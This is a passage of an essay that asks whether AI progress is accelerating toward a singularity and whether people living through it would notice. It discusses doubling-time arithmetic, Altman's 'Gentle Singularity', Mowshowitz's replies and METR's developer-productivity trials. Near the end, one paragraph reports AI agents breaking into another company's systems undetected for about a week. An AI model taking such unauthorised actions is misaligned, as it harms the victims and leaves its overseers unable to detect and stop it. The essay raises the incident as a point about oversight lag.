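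| Year of observation | Last doubling, exponential | End date by the rule | Last doubling, hyperbola | End date by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 20 years | 1820 | 240 years | 2040 |
| 1920 | 20 years | 1940 | 120 years | 2040 |
| 1980 | 20 years | 2000 | 60 years | 2040 |
| 2010 | 20 years | 2030 | 30 years | 2040 |
| 2025 | 20 years | 2045 | 15 years | 2040 |

If growth is exponential, the apparent date of the singularity recedes as fast as people approach it, as Kelly says, but if growth is hyperbolic, the date stays fixed. With good figures, Franklin could have calculated that the singularity was 240 years away, so nobody could fairly say that it had always been near.

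World output had a fairly stable predicted end date for two centuries, but since about 1960 the date has kept moving later, as in Kelly's mirage. With DeLong's estimated doubling times, the rule gives end dates between 1940 and 1980 for every doubling completed between 1765 and 1960. It gives 1990 for someone in 1975 and 2015 for someone in 1995.

Other curves with a finite end date are harder to interpret while living through them. On the curve (T/(T − t))⁶, which describes AI software when the returns to research are 1.2, the time left is about eight times as long as the last doubling. People who mistook this curve for a plain hyperbola would expect the end far too early, and those who mistook it for an exponential would not expect an end at all.

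Kurzweil doesn't rely on a finite end date. In November 2026, he still predicted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* that human thinking would expand exponentially as people merged with machines.

### Acceleration as an effect of memory

Another weakness of charts of major events is that somebody has to decide which events were major. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber observed that the intervals between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink towards zero within the next few decades, but asked whether this might only reflect how people allocate memory to the past.

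Fading memory could make history seem to accelerate even if it didn't. Suppose one notable event happens every year, and people remember one in ten of the events from ten years ago, one in a hundred from a century ago, and so on. They will remember about 2.3 events from between 10 and 100 years ago, and about the same number from between 100 and 1,000 years ago. Because the later period is a tenth as long, history will seem to have sped up roughly tenfold, and the number of remembered events per year will rise towards the present along a hyperbola.

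Comparing lists from different centuries would test this. If memory causes the crowding, each list should converge on the time it was written, as Franklin's would have, whereas real acceleration should make them all converge on the same date. Schmidhuber offered the idea as a question. It is a serious problem for charts of milestones, but a much less serious one for population, output or AI test results, where people record a quantity instead of choosing what to remember.

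### Altman's gentle singularity

The best-known recent account of a transition that feels smooth to the people living through it is *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), by the head of OpenAI. Altman says that the takeoff has started and that the world is so far much less weird than one would expect. He observes that people quickly stop being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and start wondering when it will write a novel. He writes that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is one smooth curve, and that living through it should be manageable. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000.

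This is Kelly's argument in a more reassuring form. Altman's evidence is that the years from 2020 to 2025 felt fairly normal, although in 2020 the idea of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded extraordinary. But those years belong to the slow part of the curve he describes. He also imagines AI doing a decade of research in a year, or even in a month. At the monthly rate, about fifteen years of progress would happen during a six-week parliamentary recess.

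Whether people can keep up depends on how long they need to adjust. Suppose they take a year to get used to each doubling of what AI can do. If AI's abilities double once a year, people keep up indefinitely. If they instead follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity in four years, the first doubling takes two years and the second takes one. People would cope well for those three years but learn almost nothing from them about the fourth, when every later doubling would arrive.

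In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the present the calm before the storm. He points out that the world would become strange when superintelligence is built, not when it is merely close. He also doubts that people are used to current AI. They have found a few easy uses and mostly ignored the rest, and he says that even he hasn't had time to find out everything the latest models can do. If so, some of the calm exists because these abilities go unused, and it could end quickly once people or AI agents start using them.

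Mowshowitz's main objection is that adaptation has limits. People can't adapt to something that kills them or takes the resources they need to live, and they may not be able to adapt to competitors who are better at everything. Human chess players working with programs could for a time beat programs playing alone, but then the humans stopped adding anything. Altman predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did all of this in 1000 BC, so it is a very low standard for saying that the world hasn't changed much.

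Altman went further on 25 July 2026, when he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." His 2025 essay had claimed only a "larval" form of self-improvement, as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*. Elon Musk had said the same as Altman three days before the podcast, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke only of the singularity's "foothills". According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the claim and said that Altman didn't believe it either, since Altman's own forecasts put the necessary abilities years away.

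Well-informed people disagree about whether the singularity has begun, but this is weak evidence for Kelly because much of the disagreement is about what the word means. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complains that none of the executives has said what they mean by it. TechCentral found two South African experts who agreed on a test, whether AI can improve itself, but gave opposite answers. That is only slightly better evidence for Kelly, because each might interpret the test differently.

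*The Singularity Is Not What It Seems*, a 2026 essay in *The Atlantic* by Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel, suggests that a human-made singularity may already be here. Students submit AI-written papers, teachers return AI-generated feedback, and politicians use synthetic versions of their own voices. Communities live beside enormous data centres that they feel they had no say in. Wong and Warzel blame this loss of control on human choices rather than on machines that have become too fast to follow.

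The transition may feel confusing to people living through it, but confusion is a poor measure of how fast AI is improving. Fakes and manipulation had damaged trust on social media before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was improving more slowly. People could feel overwhelmed or calm whether or not research was accelerating.

### How well people judge the pace

Altman writes that scientists already describe themselves as two or three times more productive with AI. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Robin Hanson asked whether their wages had risen as much. Wages respond slowly, so they can't settle whether the scientists are right, but direct evidence shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their productivity.

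In METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks in well-known projects to which they regularly contributed. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. For a task that takes two hours without AI, that means 143 minutes instead of the expected 91.

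The slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% range from 2% to 39%, and it applies to a small group of experts using the tools of early 2025. More interestingly, the developers still thought afterwards that AI had sped them up, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research*. If people can be wrong about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work, their sense of how fast a whole field is moving deserves little trust.

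METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now spent about 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits saved about 4%, and the range again included no effect. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the results unreliable because the people and tasks that AI helped most were likely to be missing. Some developers would no longer work without AI, even for part of an experiment.

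Others took part but withheld certain tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial says he didn't submit tasks that were too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have helped more. He could believe that AI had once slowed him down, but found it much harder to believe that the newer models did.

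METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only "very weak evidence" of how much. The speedup became harder to measure as the tools became more useful, because fewer developers were willing to work without them for comparison. Similarly, if every research group came to rely on AI, nobody could observe how fast research would have gone without it.

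Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's estimates of their own gains, which proved so poor in the first trial. In May 2026 METR published a survey that asked people how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. METR warns that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is also a self-estimate.

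People can also underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. The experts seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would get better at tests, which is compatible with the developers in the METR trial overestimating how much AI helped with work they already did well.

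Exponential growth alone could produce the second mistake. If a quantity doubles every year, next year's gain will be twice as large as last year's, so anyone who expects the same gain again will predict only half of it. If growth is hyperbolic, the prediction will fall short by a larger proportion each year.

### What an ordinary person, a researcher and a historian would see

Most people might notice nothing unusual at the start of either a sudden break or a continuous acceleration. AI reaches them through products, prices and jobs, which all change later than the technology does. Fermi's reactor started up in December 1942, but the public didn't learn what such work had led to until the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Ordinary life could likewise continue after a break inside an AI company until there was an accident, an attack or a flood of inventions.

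In a continuous acceleration, people would see smaller surprises, closer and closer together. They would have a better chance of noticing, but only if the changes reached daily life. deBoer argues in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* that how people heat their homes, travel, cook and build has changed very little since 1970, whereas someone from 1926 would have found the world of 1976 almost unrecognisable. By that standard, an ordinary person in 2026 could reasonably deny that anything was accelerating, even while AI's time horizons doubled every few months.

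A researcher in the field would notice a large break almost immediately, provided the new system was among those being tested. Suppose time horizons have been doubling every four months and AI progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast, so they double every 12 days. A laboratory that tests new models every two months would then see a 32-fold gain between tests instead of the usual 40% or so, which is too large a difference to mistake for noise.

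Continuous acceleration would be harder for the same researcher to recognise. If each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, the first four take 4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2 months. In METR's figures, doubling times calculated from one model to the next have already ranged from 2.1 to 6.2 months, so only the fourth would fall outside that range, and only slightly. Those four doublings would take nearly a year, and all the remaining ones would fit into about eight months. More data could reveal the trend earlier, but the researcher would probably still be debating whether the trend was real halfway through the takeoff.

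The people who run AI systems can also miss what those systems are doing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers only several days later. TechCentral observes that nobody intervened because nobody knew for about a week. A takeoff lasting days could be well advanced before such an investigation finished.

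A later historian could compare doubling times before and after any supposed break. But a five-year takeoff would fill only 1% of a chart covering five centuries, and at that scale a break and a continuous acceleration would both look like a vertical line. The historian would need monthly records to tell them apart, and many of the best ones may be in companies' private files, like the evidence that Anthropic kept out of METR's published assessment. If companies don't preserve these records, historians may disagree about the shape of growth in the 2020s as economists now disagree about growth before 1500.
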